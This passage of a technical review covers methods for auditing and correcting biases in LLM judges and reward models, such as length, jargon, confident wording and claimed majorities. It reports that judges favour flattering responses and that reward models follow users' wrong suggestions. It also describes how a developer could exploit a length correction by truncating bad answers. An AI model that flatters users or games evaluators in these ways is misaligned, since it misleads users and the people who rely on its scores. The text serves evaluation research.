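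But some studies that also compare judges with people get the opposite result. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, had human annotators and twelve judges compare the same responses in seven languages. Ten of the twelve judges chose the longer response more often than people did, and on average judges chose it 64.9% of the time and people 60.2%. On overall quality, the gap was almost zero when the two lengths were within 25% of each other, and 9.1 percentage points when one response was at least twice as long as the other. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that earlier work on the AlpacaEval leaderboard disagreed with theirs because it compared whole systems instead of single responses. This can't explain the results of Mikhailov and colleagues or Hou and colleagues, who also compared single responses.

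A likelier explanation is that Bridge's equation has no term for residual error. Suppose that people generally prefer the longer responses in a dataset, and that a judge makes mistakes unrelated to any listed feature. Among responses to which the judge gives the same score, the longer ones will then tend to be those that it scored too low. Length therefore helps to predict the human label even when the judge's score is known, and Bridge treats this as a sign that the judge undervalues length. For one feature and β = 1, the result is roughly

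estimated γ ≈ γ − c × (V_e / V_h)

Here c is the rise in the human score for each standard deviation of length, V_e is the variance of the judge's residual errors, and V_h is the variance of the human score among responses of equal length. If c is 0.5 and the two variances are equal, a judge with no length bias gets an estimate of −0.5. A judge that overvalues length by 0.3 gets −0.2, which has the wrong sign.

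Maia Polo and colleagues warn that their estimates depend on the model being right. They tested it on simulated judges whose response to the features was curved, but did not add residual errors of this kind. The explanation fits their finding that GPT-4.1-nano, which is smaller than GPT-4.1 and probably a less reliable judge, has the more negative estimate for length on both benchmarks. However, the two judges' scores are also on different scales.

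In the comparison by Mikhailov and colleagues, too, random errors should make the judges' preference for length look weaker, because they move a judge's rate of choosing the longer response towards 50%. The judges still chose the longer response more often than people did, so random errors can't explain the gap. The judges may have chosen longer responses for the extra content they usually contain.

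### Counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual pairs avoid the need to measure quality, because both versions should have the same quality. The effect of a feature is the average difference

effect = (1/N) Σ [J(x′_i) − J(x_i)]

where J is the evaluator's score, x_i is a response, and x′_i is the same response with more of the feature.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used such pairs to study five features: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite a response to each of 100 questions to add the feature. They then had the model rewrite the result to remove the feature, and compared the two rewrites. If they had compared a rewrite with the original response, the evaluator might have been reacting to the rewriting model's style instead of the feature. Three people judged each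 pair, and the majority choice served as the human verdict.

The researchers calculated two numbers for each feature. Skew is the share of pairs in which the evaluator prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which the evaluator disagrees with the human majority:

skew = (1/N) Σ m_i

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |m_i − h_i|

Here m_i is 1 if the evaluator prefers the version with more of the feature and 0 otherwise, and h_i is defined the same way for the human majority.

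A high skew alone doesn't show a bias relative to people. The skew for list structure was 89.5%, yet reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of these pairs, so people must have mostly preferred the lists too. Reward models were most miscalibrated on jargon and vagueness, at over 50%. LLM judges chose the flattering response in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. Across all five features, the evaluators disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

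Miscalibration is also hard to interpret on its own. If people choose the flattering version half the time, any evaluator whose choices are unrelated to theirs will disagree with them on 50% of pairs, whether it always chooses the flattering version or never does. The difference between the evaluator's skew and the human skew is a better measure of bias, and it averaged 20.5 percentage points.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in the training data that their four reward models shared. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, annotators had chosen the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. On the counterfactual pairs, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

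The reward models may have learned a shortcut from the training data. If responses with jargon were slightly better for other reasons, annotators would choose them slightly more often without liking jargon, and a reward model could learn to reward the jargon itself. This is the problem of omitted quality again, but here the reward model makes the mistake instead of the researchers. The evidence is indirect, since the imbalance for jargon is small and Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train comparison models on data without it.

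### Edits that change more than intended

A counterfactual pair measures a bias only if the edit changes nothing but the feature being tested. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples of a length edit, the longer version of a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise adds jogging, cycling, a duration of 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol. Someone who prefers the longer version may want these details rather than the extra length.

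Emotional tone is an even harder case. Lukassen and colleagues found that rewriting the better of two answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%. But both answers were correct, and the better one was mainly better for its clarity, so an emotional rewrite could remove its advantage. Some rewrites changed nearly every LLM judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which suggests that the rewrites affected the answers differently. The study had no human judgements of the rewritten answers that could settle this.

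The effect of an edit also depends on which response is edited. Earlier tests padded only the worse response. On that test, the five LLM judges from 2026 seemed to have almost no length bias, because padding changed at most 3 verdicts per 100 beyond those that changed when the same comparison was repeated without edits. Lukassen and colleagues also tested padding the better response, which changed 10 to 19 verdicts per 100. These judges penalise padding, so padding the worse response can't cause them to make an error. In contrast, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge tested, often switched to the worse response when that response was padded.

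Penalising padding probably isn't a bias, since padding makes an answer less clear. These results don't contradict those of Mikhailov and colleagues, because a judge can dislike padding and still choose long answers more often than people do. Padding and natural length are different features, so an audit should list them separately.

### An audit of twelve biases

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 judges, seven of them reward models, for twelve biases. They took pairs of responses with a human preference label and rewrote both. For length, for example, they made the preferred response shorter and the rejected one longer. Their measure, the bias sensitivity rate, is

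BSR = (verdicts right before the edit and wrong after it) / (verdicts right before the edit)

The measure covers only verdicts that were right at first, to separate biases from mistakes the judge would have made anyway. The overall rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging. For length bias alone, it ranged from 11.2% to 73.8%.

Accuracy was a poor guide to bias. Two reward models were both right on about 83% of the original pairs, but one had a bias sensitivity rate of 11.4% and the other 23.3%.

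The rate ignores verdicts that change from wrong to right, so it can exaggerate the loss of accuracy. Over 4,504 pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdict changed from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, which lowered its accuracy by only 2 percentage points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the numbers were 1,087 and 118, and its accuracy fell by more than 21 points. Zhou and colleagues report changes in both directions but not how many verdicts change when a judge sees the same pair twice.

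Their method of checking the edits may also hide some of the bias. They showed the rewritten pairs to Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept only those on which it still agreed with the human label. This removes pairs in which the edit really made the rejected response better, but also pairs in which the bias misled Gemini. For the length bias, they dropped 209 of 500 pairs. If judges tend to share errors, as Kohli and others found, the dropped pairs include many that would have misled other judges too.

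### Confident wording and claimed majorities

To test for bias toward confident wording, Zhou and colleagues made the worse response more assertive and the better one less so. To test for popularity bias, they left both responses unchanged and added a statement that most people prefer the worse one. The table gives the bias sensitivity rate for some of the judges. Reward models score each response separately, so the popularity test doesn't apply to them.

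| Judge | Confident wording | Claimed majority |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% | 19.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0% | 22.6% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% | 15.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% | 43.6% |
| Prometheus | 68.4% | 25.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, reward model) | 6.3% | – |

A judge that resists one cue may still be swayed by another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the judges least affected by confident wording, but it reversed about a fifth of its correct verdicts when told that a majority disagreed.

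The test of confident wording changes both responses at once, so it can't show whether judges reward assurance or penalize hedging. It also changes what the responses claim. "The answer is probably 3.8" is a weaker claim than "The answer is 3.8", and an evaluator who knows the answer is correct has some reason to prefer the plain statement. A better test would change one response at a time and include questions that really are uncertain, where hedging is appropriate. The test had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people respond to assurance more or less than LLM judges do.

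Claims about what most people prefer have little effect on the verdicts of newer LLM judges. In the test by Lukassen and colleagues, a claim that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse response changed 15 more verdicts per 100 than repetition alone did for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 1 to 6 more for the five judges from 2026. When explaining one verdict, Claude Sonnet 5.5 dismissed the claim on the grounds that popularity is not a measure of accuracy.

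Typed decision models varied much more, with 3 to 27 changed verdicts per 100. Two of the most affected, Perplexity's Decider and Cloudflare's Clef, are fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.8-27B. The claim changed 26 and 27 of every 100 verdicts they gave, compared with 6 for Qwen3.8-27B itself. Something in the conversion to a decision model, or in how researchers query the two kinds of model, must have increased the effect, but the experiment can't show what. A claimed 90% majority had more effect than a claimed 60% majority on all eight decision models.

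Calling this effect a bias assumes that the claim is no evidence of quality. If 90% of people really preferred a response, that would be some evidence in its favour, and an unsure evaluator would be right to consider it. In these tests, the claim always supported the worse response, so giving it any weight counted against the judge. An audit could also include true claims, to test whether the judge gives them about the right weight.

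Neither test measures popularity in the sense of familiarity. Zhou and colleagues deliberately leave out the preference for familiar content because they consider it a failure to judge quality rather than a bias.

### A checklist for an audit

1. State what zero bias means for each feature: an even split between equally good responses, or the rate at which people choose the feature.
2. Send each item twice without changes, and count only the additional changes that the edit causes. Show each pair in both orders.
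3. In a regression, include a measure of quality that doesn't come from the evaluator under test. If it comes from people who share the bias, the result shows only how far the evaluator exceeds them. Report how well the features predict each other.
4. For counterfactual pairs, rewrite both versions, and have people check a random sample for other changes. If an LLM judge filters the pairs, report how many it removed and have people check some of those as well.
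5. Put each cue on the better response and on the worse one in separate tests, and report changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right.
6. Use enough pairs. With 100 pairs, a measured skew of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Reducing this to 5 points takes nearly 400.
7. Decide in advance how large an effect has to be to matter. Lukassen and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 81 of 88 tests of decision models, but only 43 clearly exceeded their threshold of 5 verdicts per 100.
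8. Use both methods on the same evaluator. If the regression shows a preference for length and the padded pairs don't, look for something that comes with length in real responses, such as extra detail.
9. Repeat the audit when the model changes. Swapping the order of the responses changed 37 verdicts per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo beyond those that changed on repetition, but at most 6 for the judges from 2026.
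10. Save the predicted probability of error for each item, along with the list of features behind it, for use in calculating the residual errors.

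## Correcting for known biases and seeing what is left

Once researchers have measured a bias, they can try to remove it. Some corrections target a named feature, such as length, and estimate what the scores would be without its influence, but they miss any bias that nobody has named. To correct for biases without naming them, researchers compare the evaluator's labels with reference labels on a small sample, then use the difference to adjust the evaluator's average label on the remaining items. This covers every bias at once but leaves the individual labels unchanged.

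### Length and style control

In AlpacaEval, an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to the baseline's. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was both judge and baseline, so its win rate against itself was 50% by definition. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

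Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what each win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a regression of the form

P(model wins) = σ(M + φ tanh(ΔL/s) + D)

Here M is the difference in general strength between the model and the baseline, and D adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. ΔL is the difference in length and s is its standard deviation. Because tanh levels off, each extra paragraph matters less than the one before. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

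Suppose M and D sum to −0.4, φ is 1, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.76, and the model wins 59% of the time, compared with 40% without the length term.

The correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models, the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Asking Claude 2.1 for more detail still raised its corrected win rate from 25.3% to 30.3%, perhaps because the detailed answers were better.

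A developer could exploit such a correction by truncating a model's bad answers. The regression would then attribute the bad results to length and remove them. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor performance to the model first. But if long answers win because they contain more useful information, the correction still removes the credit they deserve.

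Chatbot Arena later adopted a similar method for human votes. Its ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two models' strengths determines how often one beats the other. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the leaderboard, added terms to this model for answer length and the number of headers, lists and bold passages. A later version, described in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, also controls for emoji and emotional tone. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

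Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard based on human votes, which controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Nobody could find a bias towards fast responses by reading the responses, because the text doesn't show how long they took to load.

### Calibrating a reward model's scores

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) applies the same idea to a trained reward model. The method fits a smooth curve f to the scores of many responses, with length on the horizontal axis. It estimates the height of the curve at each length mainly from responses of similar length, so the curve can bend. The corrected score of a response y is

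r′(y) = r(y) − f(length of y)

This requires no human labels and no retraining. However, the curve captures the average effect of everything that changes with length, including quality.

The curve also combines responses to different prompts. Suppose answers to prompts that call for longer responses tend to score higher, by about 1 point per hundred words, but length makes no difference among answers to the same prompt. The curve will then rise by roughly 1 point per hundred words, and subtracting it will penalize longer answers to the same prompt, where there was no length bias.

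In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found this problem when they tested the method on five reward models, each of which scored 64 answers to every prompt. When all AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four most recent models all ended up penalising length, and for three of them the correlation was further from zero than before calibration.

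On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, calibration did the reverse and left all five models favouring longer answers to the same problem. Harder problems probably get longer answers and lower scores, so scores fall with length when all the problems are combined. One reward model's top-scoring answer was correct on 71.5% of problems before calibration and 67.9% after.

### Training on counterfactual data

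Developers can also retrain the reward model with added counterfactual pairs, in which the response with more of a feature, such as jargon, is equally good or worse. Rewarding the feature then no longer helps the model predict the labels.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual pairs to reveal models' preferences for features such as flattery and jargon, then tried to correct for them. The correction cut the average gap between the models' preference for these features and people's from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement with the human majority fell much less, from 39.4% to 32.5%. The remaining disagreement can't all come from a general preference for these features, and some of it may be noise in the human verdicts.

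A reward model also learns from any unintended change in the edited responses. If the longer versions in the training pairs are padded, the model may learn to penalize thorough explanations as well as padding.

### Removing a direction from the model's internal state

A reward model converts a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and computes the score from that state. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a bias could be removed from this state without retraining the model. It used the same five reward models as the calibration test. Four are recent and accurate, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

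To find the direction for length, the researchers took correct solutions to GSM8K problems and had a language model write more verbose versions. They averaged the internal states for the verbose solutions, subtracted the average for the concise ones, and scaled the result to size 1. Because the problems and the correctness are the same in both groups, this direction, p, should mostly reflect verbosity. They then removed it from the state h of every response:

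h′ = h − α(p·h)p

The product p·h measures how far the state points in the direction of verbosity, and α sets how much of this to remove. With α = 1, nothing in that direction remains. If the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, w·h, the corrected score is

w·h′ = w·h − α(p·h)(w·p)

The term w·p is positive if the model rewards verbosity and negative if it penalises verbosity, so the same operation corrects either bias. It also removes any other information along p.

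The researchers tested how often each model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. The concise correct answers averaged 171 words, the incorrect answers 184, and the verbose correct answers 477. A model without a length bias should do equally well with both kinds of correct answer.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer preferred, before → after | Verbose correct answer preferred, before → after |
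|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa had the well-known length bias. Its 83.7% accuracy on verbose answers came entirely from their length, and without that cue it did no better than guessing on these problems.

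The four recent models had the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and had overcorrected. The Allen Institute's model preferred the correct answer 25 percentage points less often when that answer was verbose. Preferring concise answers is often reasonable, but a verbose correct answer is still better than a wrong one. Removing the direction reduced the 25-point gap to about 6 points.

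The correction also worked on other kinds of text. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of varied prompts that tests whether a reward model scores the best response highest, it reduced the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length from 0.611 to 0.067. But a correlation near zero isn't necessarily the right target, because longer responses in this benchmark may be better on average. The four recent models, which are far more accurate, had correlations between 0.27 and 0.47 before the correction, and removing the direction raised these slightly.

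Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction. The Allen Institute's model lost 1.9 points and DeBERTa lost 2.2, while the two larger Skywork models lost nothing. Fein and colleagues conclude that the correction doesn't significantly reduce accuracy, but their test only rules out a loss of 5 points or more, which is about the gap they report between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

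They also used the corrected models to choose the best of 64 answers to each GSM8K problem. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8% because DeBERTa improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The average for the other four models didn't change. For an evaluator that is already fairly accurate, removing a bias may do little to improve the answers it selects.

### What the bias against hedging had hidden

Reward models also tend to penalise expressions of doubt. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer, the models preferred it to a wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. They found a direction for hedging by comparing answers with and without this phrase. Removing that direction reduced the penalty to about zero.

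After the correction, the reward model's preference for direct answers depended on whether it could answer the question. In one test, the larger Skywork Llama model compared a direct and a hedged version of the correct answer to questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Before the correction, it preferred the direct version 99.7% of the time on questions it could otherwise answer and 98.6% of the time on questions it got wrong. Afterwards, the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%. The bias had been strong enough to hide a useful signal, the model's uncertainty.

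In a second test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and recorded which version each reward model preferred. They calculated the rank correlation between the preferred confidence and whether the model had chosen the right answer. A higher correlation means the preferred confidence is a better guide to correctness.

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
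|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Removing the direction completely more than doubled the correlation for both Qwen models but cut it by more than half for both Llama models, which had been better calibrated before the removal. In the Llama models, the direction held information about correctness as well as bias. Choosing how much of the direction to remove requires known answers, so even a correction for a named feature may need a reference sample.

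### Why agreement with the user is harder to remove

Fein and colleagues had less success with sycophancy. They added a suggested answer to the user's message and looked for a direction that separates agreement from disagreement. In most cases, removing that direction made the models less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but it usually made them less likely to follow right ones too.

On a set of varied reasoning questions, the 8B Skywork Qwen model switched to the user's wrong answer on 36.5% of the questions it could otherwise answer. Removing the direction reduced this to 16.0%. But on questions the model got wrong by itself, the removal also reduced how often a correct suggestion led it to the right answer, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The correction removed about 20 percentage points of harmful agreement but also about 40 points of helpful agreement, so it would improve overall accuracy only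 if harmful suggestions were at least twice as common as helpful ones.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states to tell the two kinds of agreement apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.49 to 0.77, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for telling verbose answers from concise ones. The lower scores make sense if a reward model treats the user's opinion as evidence, because users are often right and the model's internal state may not record whether a particular user is right.

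### When removing one bias strengthens another

A reward model can reward several features that tend to occur together, such as brevity and confident wording. Correcting for one may then give another more influence over the responses that a developer selects or trains a model to produce.

Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with the Skywork Llama reward model, subtracting a penalty for every hundred tokens (word fragments). Training without a penalty changed neither the model's stated confidence nor its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and accuracy fell from 56% to 41%.

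They attribute this to optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence, since hedging takes up words. The experiment doesn't prove that the extra confidence caused the loss of accuracy, because shorter answers also leave less room to work things out. This reward model was also an odd choice for a length correction, because it already penalised verbose answers on maths problems.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overshoots. The same correction can have different effects on models that produce different responses. The researchers recommend using the corrected reward model to select or train on new responses, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together. None of the 30 published works on corrections that they surveyed reported enough to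 show that a bias was gone and had not moved elsewhere.

### Correcting a pass rate without naming a cause

Suppose researchers only want to know what share of a model's responses is correct. Call this share θ. An evaluator with sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀ accepts a fraction q₁ of the correct responses and 1 − q₀ of the incorrect ones, so the measured pass rate is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

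Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + 1 − q₀, so

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If an LLM judge accepts 70% of responses, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%, the true share is

(0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.60

Counting confirms this. Of 1,000 responses, 600 are correct and the judge accepts 540 of them. It also accepts 160 of the 400 incorrect ones, so it accepts 700 in total. The formula works whether the 160 mistakes come from length, confident wording or something nobody has thought of.

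The error rates have to come from a sample with reference labels, and this makes the estimate uncertain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its approximate variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of responses that the judge alone has graded, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and incorrect responses in the labelled sample. With n = 1,000 and 100 labelled responses of each kind, the example's estimate of 60% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. If people graded 200 random responses and the researchers ignored the judge, the margin would be about 7 points.

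With a better judge, this correction can beat human labels alone. Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for this to happen, even when the judge grades unlimited responses. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met their condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval.

The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for the labelled sample and the responses under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example in which they differ. Two judges graded answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, made it appear 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of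 error rates widened this false gap to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval from 19.4 to 49.3.

The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with sensitivity and specificity summing to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen. The formula divides by this sum minus 1, so a small mismatch in the rates becomes a large error. Estimating the rates separately for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to be useful.

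### Prediction-powered inference and its limit

Prediction-powered inference skips the error rates and estimates the judge's average error directly. With N responses that only the judge has scored and n that also have reference labels,

estimate = average judge score on the N responses + average of (reference − judge) on the n responses

Suppose the judge accepts 70% of 10,000 responses. On a random sample of 200 others, it accepts 140, but only 120 are correct according to the reference labels. The judge's pass rate on the sample is 10 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 responses is 60%. The same method works for numerical scores.

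PPI++, a refined version, gives the judge's scores less weight when they predict the reference labels poorly. On Fiedler's biology questions, it correctly favoured Gemma but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. The method's weakness is that the labelled sample must resemble the responses under test. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate is biased if the share of correct responses differs between the sample and the test responses, while the formula based on sensitivity and specificity still works.

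Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much labelling a judge can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the reference labels. When both are yes-or-no, no unbiased method that uses random samples and only these verdicts can make n labels worth more than

n / (1 − ρ²)

For the judge with 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity, ρ² is 0.29, so 200 reference labels combined with the judge's verdicts give at most the precision of 280 labels. This would reduce the margin of error from about 7 percentage points to 6. More verdicts from the judge can't improve precision beyond this limit, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of reference labels.

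Dorner and colleagues then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with the reference at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. The judge can then at best halve the number of reference labels needed. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge rejects all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones. The judge is right 90% of the time, as often as the model. But only half of the answers it rejects are wrong, and each reference label used with the judge is worth 1.8 labels used without it.

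The bound matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge. It doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where a strong judge grades a weak model. In tests with yes-or-no verdicts on MMLU and MT-Bench (a set of chatbot comparisons), the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading 2024 models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below two, even when a stronger model judged a weaker one.

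### Correct averages and wrong labels

In the example of 1,000 responses, the corrected pass rate is exactly right, but 220 labels are still wrong: the judge accepted 160 incorrect responses and rejected 60 correct ones. The formula gives each of the 700 accepted responses the same 77% chance of being correct, so it can't be used to identify the 160 mistakes among them. A developer who trains a reward model on these labels will include all 220 errors in the training data.

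Correcting individual scores for a named feature changes some labels, and some of those changes are for the worse. Leaving out the pairs that look like software versions, the invented evaluator of decimals errs on 30% of pairs when the wrong response is longer and 10% when the right one is. If its length bias is equally strong in both directions on the logit scale, removing the bias gives an error rate of about 18% in both cases. The average error rate falls only from 20% to 18%, because the bias had also been preventing errors when the right response was longer.

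To see what is left, researchers need reference labels for individual items and the evaluator's verdicts on those items before and after the correction. They can then count the errors that disappeared, remained or were introduced. The remaining errors are the ones to examine for undocumented causes, while new errors may mean that the correction removed something useful. Bridge, which relates a judge's scores to human scores through named features, also needs human labels to estimate its corrections.

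| Correction | What it removes | What it leaves | What it may damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rates and style control | The part of a model's average result that goes with the listed features | Individual verdicts and unlisted biases | Credit for better content that comes with length or formatting |
| Post-hoc reward calibration | The overall trend of scores with length | Length effects that differ between prompts | Fair comparisons between answers to the same prompt |
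| Training on counterfactual data | Some of the learned preference for the edited feature | Features that nobody edited | The preference for anything else the edits changed; it may overshoot |
| Removing an internal direction | The part of the score that depends on that direction | Biases that no single direction captures | Useful information in the same direction, such as helpful agreement |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Bias in a pass rate, whatever its cause | Every wrong label | Comparisons between models on which the judge has different error rates |
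| Prediction-powered inference | Bias in any average, whatever its cause | Every wrong label | Accuracy of the estimate, if the labelled sample is unrepresentative |

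## Testing whether the remaining errors are predictable

Errors that remain after every correction may be noise, or they may follow an undocumented pattern. Researchers can test this by trying to predict them. If a model given the whole item predicts an evaluator's errors better than a model given only the documented biases, the remaining errors follow some pattern. The test doesn't show whether that pattern reflects knowledge of the right answer.

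### The held-out comparison

The test needs items with reference labels and the evaluator's verdicts on them, with at least some items judged twice. For each item, researchers record whether the evaluator erred. Then they:

1. Set aside about a fifth of the prompts, with all the responses to them, for the final comparison.
2. Use the other items to fit a model that predicts the chance of error from the documented biases alone, such as how much longer the wrong response is.
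3. Fit a flexible model on the same items that sees everything: the prompt, the responses, the reference label and the listed features. A fine-tuned language model would do.
4. Score both models on the held-out items.
5. Estimate from the repeated verdicts the best score that any model could reach.

The usual score is the log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Suppose an evaluator is wrong on 25% of items, and a model predicts a 25% chance of error every time. The model loses 2 bits when the evaluator errs and 0.415 bits when it doesn't, for an average of 0.811 bits. This is the entropy of the errors, and a useful model needs a lower average loss.

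The rest of this example is also invented:

| | Held-out loss (bits) | Improvement (bits) | Share of what is predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every item | 0.811 | – | 0% |
| Known biases only | 0.750 | 0.061 | 23% |
| Flexible model | 0.660 | 0.151 | 58% |
| Noise floor | 0.550 | 0.261 | 100% |

The noise floor is the loss of a perfect model, which gives the evaluator's exact chance of error on each item. Its loss is still 0.550 bits per item, because an inconsistent evaluator can judge the same item correctly one time and incorrectly the next. Only the difference between 0.811 and 0.550, or 0.261 bits, is predictable. The known biases account for 0.061 of those 0.261 bits, or 23%.

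The flexible model explains 58% of the predictable part of the errors. It explains 0.090 bits more than the known biases do, which is the evidence that the list of known biases is incomplete. The other 42% comes from errors that the evaluator makes consistently but that neither model can predict. More data or a better model might explain some of it. In the earlier decomposition of error entropy, residual systematic error would be about 0.200 bits here, and the flexible model explains nearly half of it.

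### Estimating the noise floor

The noise floor is the average of h(q) over all items, where q is the evaluator's chance of error on an item and h(q) is the entropy of that error. Two verdicts per item don't reveal each q, but they do limit the average. If the evaluator chooses between two labels and the verdicts are independent, they differ with probability 2q(1 − q). Let d be the share of items on which they differ. Then

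2d ≤ noise floor ≤ (2d)^0.72

This follows from a standard inequality, which says that h(q) lies between 4q(1 − q) and the same quantity raised to the power 0.72.

If the evaluator in the example changed its verdict on 24.7% of items, the floor would lie between 0.49 and 0.60 bits. Assuming that q follows a beta distribution, as Yang and colleagues did for repeated votes, gives a floor of 0.55 bits. Depending on where the floor lies in that range, the known biases capture 19% to 29% of what is predictable, and the flexible model captures 48% to 72%. More verdicts per item would narrow the range. Researchers can also score the models by squared error, for which the floor is exactly d/2.

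The noise floor is less informative for evaluators that almost always repeat their verdicts. Six of the typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts, so their noise floor can't exceed about 0.025 bits. Nearly all their errors are predictable in principle, but some may depend on trivial details of wording that no model could learn from a few thousand examples. If so, a large share of predictable but unexplained error is weak evidence of an undiscovered bias. Researchers could reword each item without changing its meaning before repeating it, so that sensitivity to wording counts as noise.

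### Completeness

The percentages in the example are a version of a measure from economics. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, define completeness as the share of the predictable variation in behaviour that a model captures:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

The working paper *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) estimates the best achievable error from many people's responses to the same question. The best prediction for a question is then the average or most common response to it.

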